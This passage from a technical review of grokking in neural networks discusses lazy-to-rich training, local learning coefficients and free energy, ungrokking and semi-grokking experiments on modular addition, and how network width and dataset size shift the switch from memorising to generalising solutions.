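The output scale also controls grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. With γ = 0.5, increasing the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and increasing γ to 1.4 then brought it back. But this transformer did not stay lazy for long: its loss soon departed from that of the linear approximation, even though it still generalised late. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

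The two-layer networks in *Why Do You Grok?* fit the theory better. Their kernels changed orders of magnitude more after the networks had fitted the training data than before. Starting from smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point, which rescaling the inputs, targets or outputs can also correct.

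### Why the lazy solution gives way

Lyu and colleagues explain the timing for networks that start with large weights and train with weak weight decay. Let R be the initial size of the weights and α the strength of weight decay. Early in training the weights shrink to about R × e^(−αt) at time t, but their direction hardly changes.

Since the output of an L-layer network without bias terms grows as the weight size to the power L, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data as long as the weights are large, and the network behaves like its initial kernel. The weights lose this leverage when their size falls to about 1, at time

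t ≈ (1/α) × ln R

At this point, the network makes the sharp move that Lyu and colleagues proved, from the kernel solution toward one with a small norm. With large enough initial weights, the move takes a tiny fraction of the waiting time. By the formula, halving the weight decay doubles the wait, and making the initial weights ten times as large adds 2.3/α to it. In a ReLU network of width 1,024 trained on addition modulo 97, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed generalisation, as the theory predicts.

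In their matrix-completion example, they trained a model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table. The kernel solution reproduces those entries and fills every other cell with zero, like a lookup table. The late solution recovers the whole table as the product of one row and one column. Training loss became small after about 10 steps, but test loss dropped only after about a million.

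In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training likewise converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly toward the rich one. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive a cause for such a drift. Weight decay stops the network from fitting its targets exactly, even when training accuracy is 100%. If the kernel is fixed and the loss is squared error, the share of a target pattern that remains unfitted is

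Lα / (Λ + Lα)

where Λ is the kernel's strength for that pattern and α is normalised to match the scale of the loss. With L = 2 and α = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 has only 2% of its size missing, while one of strength 0.01 has 67% missing. The remaining error is therefore largest, relative to the target, for the patterns that the current features represent worst. In a simplified model with one pattern, this error strengthens the kernel for that pattern, provided that correcting the output makes the network more sensitive in the same direction. Pracher and colleagues assume this condition and do not derive it.

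The predicted delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), as in Notsawo and colleagues' proof. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this scaling on modular addition, using an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays for a simple network and a 42 × 45 grid for a transformer. But they point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing. The delay alone is therefore weak evidence for feature learning, and researchers also need to measure how the kernel or the hidden neurons change.

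### The training signal in a wide network

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, follows the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. At first, the output layer fits the training data using random hidden features. Once it has settled, the useful part of the gradient has a strength of

α / ((c₁n + α)(c₂D + α))

where D is the number of training examples and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the activation function. Without weight decay, this late signal is zero. When c₁n is much larger than α, doubling the width halves the signal, and at infinite width it vanishes, so the hidden layer never learns features. This is another derivation of lazy training, and it too depends on the scaling, since Tian holds the size of the initial hidden weights fixed as the network widens.

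A network of width 2,048, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 71, grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero weight decay. Tian suggests that Kumar and colleagues didn't need weight decay for grokking because the output layer settles slowly under plain gradient descent, so the hidden layer has time to receive a useful signal first.

What the hidden neurons learn depends on the data. Tian proves that, as long as the signal has the form above, each neuron independently climbs an "energy" function, which measures how well its activity predicts the labels. For neurons that square their inputs, with an odd modulus and the full addition table, every peak is a single-frequency wave. About p × log p randomly chosen pairs are enough to preserve these peaks. With poorly chosen data, such as examples that all have the same answer, the peak can be a memorising solution instead.

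The wave features also need fewer neurons. For p = 113, 2p − 2 = 224 neurons with complex-valued weights are enough to reproduce the whole table, whereas one neuron per pair would take 12,769.

Near the boundary between the two kinds of peak, the learning rate can determine whether the network generalises. On addition modulo 127, with the same width and the same 20% of the pairs for training, the network generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but reached a non-generalising solution at 0.005.

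Tian's account also suggests a width effect separate from lazy training. If neurons choose their frequencies independently, a narrow network may miss some of them. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and if all are equally likely, it would take about 258 neurons on average to find every one. Missing some does limited harm, because a network can work well with a handful of frequencies, and the gradient later shifts toward the missing ones.

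### A phase transition that width can drive

Rubin and colleagues study the distribution of solutions that a network reaches after long training with noisy gradients, instead of following its path over time. For modular addition, the outcome depends on a quantity they call the effective interaction:

u = 2σ_a²p² / (nσ⁴)

Here σ² is the noise level and σ_a²/n is the variance that the output weights would have without any data. When u is small, the hidden weights fluctuate around zero with no trigonometric pattern. Once u passes a critical value, some neurons jump to such a pattern while the others stay as they were. As u rises further, nearly all the neurons switch. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a first-order phase transition.

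Since n is in the denominator, widening the network lowers u and can move the network back across the transition. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculated that trigonometric neurons first appear as the noise falls to about 0.227 and dominate below about 0.175. If the noise stays at 0.175 and σ_a² is unchanged, widening the network to about 1,680 neurons returns u to the value at which trigonometric neurons first appeared, and a still wider network should lose them.

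Here the formula predicts that adding width alone would change the kind of solution, but Rubin and colleagues varied the noise in their calculations, not the width. The modular-addition analysis also uses the whole table and a specially chosen extra penalty on the weights, so it describes which features form, not how well a network does on held-out pairs.

The researchers did train networks on a different task, learning a cubic function, and found the predicted transition as they lowered the noise. Those networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a fixed kernel would need about 500,000.

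The effect of width again depends on the scaling. Mean-field scaling divides both σ_a² and σ² by a factor proportional to n. The factor enters the denominator of u squared, so it cancels the n, and widening the network no longer moves it across the transition.

### Laziness and circuit efficiency

This account could explain why the generalising circuit is slow to learn, which the theory of circuit efficiency leaves open. If that circuit needs new features and the memorising circuit can use the initial ones, a lazy network will memorise first. Lyu and colleagues' late solution also has a small norm for the margin it achieves, which makes it efficient in roughly Varma and colleagues' sense, so efficiency could still explain which circuit the network ends up with.

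Kumar and colleagues agree that there are two kinds of solution and that the memorising one comes first, but they reject efficiency as the reason for the switch, because their generalising networks had larger norms than the memorising ones they replaced. Those runs did not penalise large norms, however, so they are weak evidence against efficiency as the explanation when training uses weight decay.

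Experiments that change the output scale could separate the two explanations. Scaling up the output lowers the norm that each circuit needs by the same proportion, so if the efficiency explanation is right, the critical dataset size should stay the same, provided that training runs long enough to reach the best solution. If the lazy-training explanation is right, the delay should change a great deal, and a network with a fixed training budget may never generalise.

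The same reasoning gives a test for width. One could widen networks under both 1/√n and mean-field scaling, keeping the task and data fixed. If wider networks memorise for longer only under 1/√n scaling, laziness is the likely cause. If the dataset size needed for generalisation shifts similarly under both, a change in the circuits' relative efficiency is the more plausible cause. Laziness alone cannot explain why Huang and colleagues' wider transformers needed fewer examples, because greater laziness should have made them need more.

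The two accounts also differ on ungrokking, which the efficiency theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues describe a transition from lazy to rich learning, which doesn't explain why a network would go back. Tian's version can explain ungrokking, because shrinking the dataset changes which peaks the neurons can settle on.

Laziness is least useful for predicting silent switches between two circuits that both generalise. The Clock and the Pizza both rely on learned trigonometric features, so both belong to the rich regime, and we cannot tell from a network's laziness which one it will learn. Ranking them requires a measure that applies within that regime. Candidates include efficiency and the local learning coefficient, for which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives separate lazy and feature-learning formulas.

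## Theory: the trade-off between fit and complexity

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room a network's parameters have to move before its loss gets worse, with a lower LLC meaning more room. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. According to this theory, a solution that fits the data slightly worse can still be favored over one that fits better if many more parameter settings produce it, but this advantage disappears as the dataset grows.

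### Counting the good parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum of the loss and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC.

With two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂², the set of parameters with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, so the set is a cross with long arms, and λ = 1/4. Halving ε halves the area of the disc but reduces the area of the cross by only about 16%. Halving a small error therefore takes λ more bits to specify the parameters.

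If a model has d parameters and each one affects its output separately, λ = d/2. Redundant parameters make λ smaller than d/2, so parameter count is a poor measure of a neural network's complexity.

### Free energy

Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting a weight rather than picking one setting. The weight equals the setting's prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. These weights make up the posterior.

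A solution's share of the posterior is the total weight of its neighbourhood. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the minimum add little to it, and the volume of the rest is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The solution with the lowest free energy has the largest share.

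Suppose solution A is simple and solution B is more complex but fits better. They exchange dominance when their free energies are equal:

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

With a loss gap of 0.01 per example and an LLC gap of 20, the right-hand side is 2,000, which puts the crossover near 19,800 examples. Below that number, the simpler solution has the higher posterior probability. The change is abrupt, with odds of about 1,100 to 1 for the simpler solution at 19,000 examples and about 57,000 to 1 for the more complex one at 21,000.

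If both solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the solution with the lower LLC is favoured at any dataset size. Cullen and colleagues apply this to grokking, where memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss. They propose that the generalising solution has the lower LLC and that training eventually moves toward it.

Measurements on trained networks support that order. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) trained some networks on modular addition and others on random tables, which can only be memorised. The LLC of the generalising networks rose linearly with the modulus p. For tables of up to 25 symbols, the LLC of the memorising networks nearly equalled the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. This resembles Varma and colleagues' argument for a critical dataset size,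 with the LLC in place of the parameter norm. But the two groups of networks learned different tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

### A switch at 600 examples

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) had already tested the crossover formula on a network small enough to solve almost exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Each input has an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the arrow tips form regular polygons. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

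| Solution | LLC | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The LLC gap of 1.5 comes from three parameters, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, which are free to vary in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon. Each contributes 0.5 to the gap.

The two-term formula puts the crossover at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues added a term for the prior and got 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, so the theory predicted the switch well only with the prior term included.

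That correction is half the squared parameter norm, which is 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon. A prior centred on zero is the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay, so circuit efficiency also affects the free energy. With a fixed prior, the norm term doesn't grow with n. Ordinary training instead adds a fixed penalty to the average loss, which is equivalent to multiplying the norm term in the free energy by n. On a large dataset, a difference in norm could then outweigh a difference in LLC, whose contribution grows only as log n.

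Gradient descent behaved differently from the posterior. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, well past the crossover, and started most of them near a square. Some moved on to a pentagon, and each of these steps lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. None went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has much higher posterior probability at that dataset size. The two solutions may lie too far apart, or a barrier of high loss may separate them.

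Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior, but some posterior transitions may not occur in training. Their calculations supported the hypothesis for most of the training transitions and were inconclusive for two. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses a similar trade-off between fit and complexity to describe how transformers change during training.

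### Formulas for modular addition

Cullen and colleagues derived exact LLC formulas for a network with d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons that square their inputs. The LLC depends on how many independent changes to the weights alter the network's function. Each neuron has d incoming and p outgoing weights, but one kind of change has no effect: doubling the incoming weights quadruples the squared activity, and dividing the outgoing weights by four cancels this. That leaves d + p − 1 changes per neuron, and each adds a half:

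λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

The LLC stops rising at p × d(d+1)/4, once the network can produce every quadratic function of its inputs. The formula holds for generic solutions, in which the neurons have no special relationship to one another.

In modular addition, each of the two numbers is represented as a list of p values, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so d = 2p. The formulas for each kind of solution are below, with values for p = 53.

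| Solution | LLC | Width 256 | Width 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel (Theorem 5.1) | r/2, at most 3pK/2 | at most 20,352 | at most 40,704 |
| Lazy (Theorem 5.2) | p × min(l, K)/2 | at most 6,784 | at most 13,568 |
| Memorising (Corollary 5.3) | from p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2 | 2,783 to 6,784 | 2,783 to 13,568 |
| Feature-learning (Corollary 5.4) | K(3p − 1)/2 | 20,224 | 40,448 |

The kernel formula applies to the network's linear approximation, and r is the number of independent ways its output can change. The lazy formula applies to a network with frozen hidden weights, where l is the number of independent directions available to its random features. The memorising range follows from the lazy formula when K is above 2p − 1 and far below p².

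The memorising and generalising values never cross as K grows. The feature-learning value is always nearly three times the upper limit for memorising. Saturation does not make them cross either, because the feature-learning value levels off at p²(2p + 1)/2, which is above the lazy formula's maximum of p²(2p − 1)/2.

Cullen and colleagues' account of grokking requires the opposite, that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. They note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons, K_eff, and that K_eff then replaces K in the feature-learning formula. The generalising value is guaranteed to be below the memorising limit only if K_eff is less than about K/3, or 172 neurons at width 512. This threshold may need to be lower, because an unused neuron with nonzero incoming weights still has p outgoing weights that must stay near zero.

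More basically, the formulas describe different models. The memorising formula counts only changes to the output weights, while the feature-learning formula counts changes to all the weights. If the memorising network's hidden weights could change too, its LLC could be just as high. The formulas therefore do not show which solution has the higher posterior probability in the full network.

The feature-learning formula also fails in wide networks. At p = 53 and width 1,024, the settings of Cullen and colleagues' main training example, it gives 161,792 independent changes. But the network produces only 53 × 53 × 53 = 148,877 output numbers over the whole addition table, too few to distinguish that many changes.

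The predicted trends matched experiments better. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC rose linearly with both p and K, although networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network does not simply learn a narrow network's solution and leave the extra neurons unused. Panickssery and Vaintrob, using a different architecture, found that the LLC rose much less than in proportion to network size. How fast a generalising circuit's complexity grows with width therefore seems to depend on the architecture or the training. Comparing absolute LLC values does little to settle this, because Cullen and colleagues' estimates for a single trained model varied by orders of magnitude with the estimator's settings.

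### From a posterior to a training run

The free-energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the dataset grows, whereas in a training run the dataset is fixed and the network changes over time. Cullen and colleagues separate the two, using the LLC to rank the solutions and the training dynamics to explain whether and when the network moves between them.

Noise links the two. Gradient descent usually estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Under idealised assumptions, the noise from this sampling makes it sample from a posterior in which the loss is divided by a temperature T. This temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. n/T then replaces n in the free energy. In the earlier example, raising T from 1 to 2 would move the crossover from 19,800 examples to 39,600, so more noise favours the simpler solution.

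Lau and colleagues saw this pattern in an image classifier, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. But a higher learning rate could make Tian's networks memorise. Tian's explanation is that small steps keep the generalising solution within reach, while large steps take the network to a non-generalising solution with a higher value of the energy function that its neurons maximise. The learning rate therefore affects which solutions a network can reach as well as how strongly it favours simple ones.

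Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, extend the theory to account for which regions gradient descent can reach. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that training settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for this reachability. Their derivation assumes that the LLC is roughly constant across the region, so it applies better to a network settling into one solution than to one switching between two.

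Without noise, the link can fail entirely. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that reducing the noise to zero and then training forever can give a different result from training forever and then reducing the noise to zero. Noise-free gradient descent can stay stuck in a solution that even slight noise would eventually let it leave.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts when a switch happens. The hypothesis, borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates, was that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada judged the result consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. In the toy model of superposition, even the direction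 of the relationship depended on the method for detecting transitions. Neither result is surprising, because a chemical reaction's speed depends on the barrier between two states, not their energy difference, and the experiments did not measure the barrier.

### Changing the width changes the space

Solutions can be compared by free energy only within one parameter space. Networks of width 128 and width 256 have different parameter spaces and different priors, so comparing one solution's free energy at width 128 with another's at width 256 doesn't show which a network will learn. The relevant comparison is which solution has the lower free energy at each width.

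Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the loss gap stays at 0.01. The posterior favors the simpler solution as long as the LLC gap is above about 10.9. If widening the network reduced the LLC gap from 20 to 10, the posterior would switch to the complex solution with no change in the data. In this theory, width can cause a switch only if it affects the two solutions unequally. To predict a switch, we would need both LLCs as functions of width, both measured in the same full parameter space.

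Extra width doesn't necessarily raise complexity. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) considers ReLU networks that are larger than their task requires. It proves that if the inputs are bounded or non-negative, the coefficient of log n is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data, however large the fitted network is. The posterior can therefore favor a simple solution in a wide network. The rising LLCs reported by Cullen and colleagues suggest that gradient descent doesn't always find one, although their network squares its inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

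A low LLC does not guarantee generalisation when the architectures differ. On a task involving sine waves, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network that memorised with a linear model that generalised using Fourier features. The memorising network had the lower LLC, apparently because many of its parameters were redundant. Width may also change how strongly training favours simplicity. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), the complexity penalty that best fitted transformers' behaviour shrank as their layers widened, and a smaller penalty favours memorisation.

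In a silent switch between two generalising circuits, both have the same loss, so only their LLCs and the prior could determine which has the higher posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues' generic formula can't rank such circuits, because it gives every generic solution of the same width and modulus the same value. Measured LLCs may not separate them easily either. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that networks using four to seven frequencies had LLCs within about 10% of one another.

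## Experiments that vary the amount of data at a fixed model size

The theory of circuit efficiency makes predictions about data that researchers can test without changing the network. Varma and colleagues tested them on addition modulo 113, changing only the training data, the weight decay and the random seed.

### Measuring each circuit alone

Varma and colleagues tested whether a larger training set makes only memorising circuits less efficient, using networks that each contained a single kind of circuit. They produced memorising networks by replacing the correct answers with random ones, which left no rule to learn. For generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits.

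For each run, the researchers recorded the correct answer's logit, the parameter norm and the dataset size. They sorted the runs into six bands by logit and plotted norm against dataset size within each band. As predicted, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones.

The random seed mattered a lot, though. Norms varied much more among memorising networks than among generalising ones, and in extreme cases a memorising network could be more efficient than a generalising one. The critical dataset size therefore differs from run to run.

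Truong and colleagues provide indirect support for the flat curves. On addition modulo 59, they recorded the norm when a network reached 90% test accuracy. The norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. They did not hold the logits fixed, so this doesn't measure efficiency directly.

A network may need less capacity to memorise a real addition table than to memorise random answers, because a + b equals b + a and it can store one answer for both orders. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, saw signs of this in a transformer learning addition. Before it grokked, its test accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero. The reduction should be small near the critical size, however, because in a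 random 12% of the table, reversed duplicates lower the number of separate facts to store by only about 6%.

### Taking data away from a network that generalises

In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a subset and tested the networks on the removed pairs. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each.

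Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero on the smallest subsets, and at around 800 to 1,000 pairs it settled near 70% in some networks. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference.

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The networks in this experiment trained on no new material and already answered every remaining example correctly. They changed because memorising the few examples left was more efficient, requiring a smaller parameter norm than keeping the rule.

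Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, stopping training after 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero, and on most, where the drop occurred did not depend on weight decay.

Very long training can also undo much of a model's generalisation, even when the data does not change. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and a modular-addition transformer for far longer than usual. Both generalised and later lost much of their test accuracy, while training accuracy remained perfect. In the digit classifier, the collapse was large without weight decay and slight with it. Training time alone probably does not explain ungrokking, because Varma and colleagues used weight decay and the outcome depended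 on how many examples they kept.

### Training from scratch near the critical size

Theorem D.4 does not settle whether two similarly efficient circuits coexist in a real network. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs.

At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs, for example, spent 10 million epochs at about 55% before its norm suddenly dropped and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

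They also expect that many of the unfinished runs would have generalised fully with more training. The six cases are weak evidence for a permanent mixture, since some may only have been long pauses. Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking, but their published accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, so a middling accuracy could come from some runs generalising fully and others not at all.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trained a much smaller transformer, with 11,856 parameters, on the operation ab + cd modulo 10. Individual runs were mostly all-or-nothing. Four of ten seeds generalised from 2,000 examples, and all ten did from 3,000. Near the data threshold for generalising, rounding errors could decide the outcome. In one set of comparisons, changing the number of processor threads reversed the result for 49 of 300 seeds, although this only alters the order in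 which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The overall success rate did not detectably change, but these reversals make a single run near the threshold poor evidence of where the threshold lies.

### A gradual change inside the network

Varma and colleagues also estimated the strength of the two circuits within the same network. They split the network's logits into a part that fits the trigonometric pattern and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. For the ungrokking runs, they divided the generalising part's logit for the correct answer by the memorising part's logit for it.

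Among networks with similar norms, this ratio rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. Most of this change doesn't affect accuracy, because a network whose generalising circuit is a thousand times stronger than its memorising circuit gives the same answers as one where it is a million times stronger. As in the two-table simulation, accuracy changes sharply where the two circuits are close in strength, even though the ratio changes smoothly.

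Accuracy in these runs also looks smooth when plotted against dataset size. The largest subset is less than four times the size of the smallest, so on average about 25% more data multiplies the ratio by ten. The model's answers to different inputs may also switch from wrong to right at slightly different dataset sizes.

The result gives a rough estimate of κ, which in Theorem D.4 determines whether circuits can coexist. If the memorising circuit's squared norm grows in proportion to the amount of data, a millionfold change over this range requires κ to be about 1.8, just below the cutoff of 2.

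The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size. Both circuits favour the correct answer on training examples, so the trigonometric part probably includes some of the memorising circuit's output. In semi-grokking runs, the estimated memorising logit was strongly negative. A ratio also becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for the switch with a measure that doesn't assume a trigonometric circuit. They trained 50 transformers for each combination of modulus and training share, and measured how much of the variation in internal activity lay along its five main directions. This concentration increased around a training share of 39–42%, more sharply for larger moduli. But near the boundary, the 50 networks did not form the two distinct clusters that might appear if each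 had learned one circuit or the other. Bi and colleagues reject a smooth crossover but leave open whether the transition is continuous or involves a jump.

### Why the estimates of the critical size differ

Networks that had first learned the full table reached about 70% test accuracy when trained on subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. This difference would not arise if the critical size depended only on the most efficient circuit of each kind.

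But Varma and colleagues point out that training does not always find those circuits. A network already trained on the whole table starts with a good generalising circuit, which can remain competitive when training continues on a smaller dataset. Training from random weights has to find such a circuit using only the smaller dataset, and may find a less efficient one or none.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers another possible explanation, hysteresis, in which a network stays in its current kind of solution until noise from randomly chosen training batches carries it over a barrier of higher loss. The true crossover could then lie between the two estimates, with networks on either side remaining in the kind of solution they started in.

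The final training losses count against that reading of the lower estimate. In all the ungrokking runs, the loss was lower than that of a network trained from random weights on the same amount of data, so the networks that started with the rule were not stuck in a worse solution. The networks trained from random weights may well have been stuck, especially since Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every step and so had no batch noise.

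Differences in training time make the estimates diverge further, because networks generalise much more slowly when data are scarce. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that a network with close to the threshold amount of data took about 3,500 steps to generalise, compared with 500 when it had plenty, while the time to memorise hardly changed. An experiment that stops early will therefore give a higher threshold, as the following results for modular addition suggest.

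| Experiment | Starting point | Length of training | Approximate threshold, as a share of all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking | Trained on the full table | To convergence | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | Random | Tens of millions of epochs | 16% |
| Singh and colleagues | Random | Up to 30,000 iterations | 25–30% |
| Bi and colleagues | Random | Up to 40,000 steps | 39–42% |

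The experiments also differ in architecture, modulus and the criterion for a switch, so training time cannot explain every gap between their results. Even so, none of 16 networks in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) generalised from 25% of the pairs within the training budget, though about half that share was eventually enough in the run with 1,532 pairs.

When training was limited, the share of Ootani's runs that generalised also depended on weight decay. As weight decay increased, that share rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. This does not contradict the ungrokking result, because the networks in that experiment already had a generalising circuit and did not have to learn one before training ended.

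### Competing neurons

Merrill and colleagues found competition at the level of individual neurons in a different task. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network isn't told which three. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using five seeds.

To find the neurons that determined the predictions, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, a large part of the network was necessary. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These numbers match two known ways to compute the product, one of which uses a neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of three inputs. Four neurons can also compute the product, but none of the runs learned this solution.

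Shortly before test accuracy rose, the incoming weights of these few neurons began to grow rapidly while those of the others decayed. By the time the network generalised, the small group could reproduce its predictions on its own, and the remaining neurons had become worse at matching them. This is good evidence that one group replaced another, but weaker evidence about the cause, because Merrill and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons during training or vary the amount of data.

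The memorising and generalising circuits need not be separate, however. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking on modular addition, permutations and the product task. In their account, the network's internal representation improves gradually from early in training, while the final layer quickly adapts to the training examples and gives poor answers on new ones. The two circuits could then share most of the network and differ mainly in how the final layer uses the shared part.

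Replacement also looks less typical in some language tasks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on data with some wrong labels and found that the generalising circuits appeared to be subsets of the memorising ones. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and concluded that grokking fits memorised facts into existing circuits. Memorisation and generalisation seem to build on each other here, so a theory in which one displaces the other may not apply.

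### Data and capacity are not interchangeable

For modular addition, the ungrokking experiments show that the amount of data can change the balance between two competing solutions. Every network had the same width, so the experiments don't test whether capacity can also change it.

Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise. They would have needed more if only the ratio of examples to storage mattered, because doubling a network's storage would then have the same effect as halving its data.

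Blaming a failure on too little capacity is equally risky. Ootani's small transformer failed on all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, so the task looked too hard for a network of that size. But the same network learned it almost perfectly with 40%. To separate the effects of capacity and data, researchers need to repeat the full range of dataset sizes at several widths and measure whether the amount of data needed to learn the task changes.

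## Experiments that vary width when one solution generalises and the other does not

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on addition modulo 113, varying both the width and the number of training examples. For each of seven widths from 32 to 64, they used training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, in steps of 200, with 11 random seeds per setting. Every network memorised its training pairs within a few epochs. Accuracy on the pairs left out of training became nearly perfect at about 3,000 training pairs for width 64, but only at about 4,000 for width 32. The researchers took these numbers as the critical dataset sizes and concluded that the critical size falls as width grows.

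In a second experiment, they measured how much each network could memorise. They trained the networks on all 12,769 pairs with random answers, so there was no rule to learn, but gave a + b and b + a the same answer because real sums have that symmetry. Wider networks could reproduce a larger share of the answers, and this share hardly varied between seeds.

### Two curves and four zones

One curve falls with width and the other rises, so they cross. Huang and colleagues plotted both with model size on the horizontal axis and the number of training examples on the vertical axis. The curves divide the plot into four zones.

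| Zone | Number of training examples | What the network does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progression | More than it can memorise | Memorises some examples, then partly generalises |
| "Ungrokking" | Fewer than it can memorise, and well below the critical size | Memorises and never generalises |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Memorises, then reaches middling validation accuracy |
| Grokking | Above the critical size, but few enough to memorise | Memorises, then generalises fully |

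"Pure memorisation" would be a clearer name for the second zone, because its networks never generalised, unlike those in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments.

Progression and grokking both involve late generalisation, but Huang and colleagues argue that their causes differ. A network of width 8 cannot store 3,000 examples, so beyond a certain point it can lower its training loss only by learning part of the rule. In runs where this happened, training and validation accuracy rose together and the parameter norm increased. At width 64, training accuracy was already perfect before the network generalised, and the norm fell during generalisation, which fits a switch to a more efficient circuit. Progression was less reliable than grokking, and some seeds at width 8 never showed it clearly.

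### Widening a network while the data stay fixed

The diagram offers an explanation for double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as a model grows. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on models of 15 widths from 4 to 100, again with 11 seeds per width.

| Training pairs | Zones crossed as width increases | Average validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
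| 2,600 | Progression, pure memorisation, semi-grokking | Rises, drops to zero at widths 24 to 40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Progression, semi-grokking, grokking | Rises, dips at widths 28 to 36, then becomes nearly perfect |
| 4,000 | Progression, grokking | Rises throughout |

With 5,000 pairs the result was the same as with 4,000.

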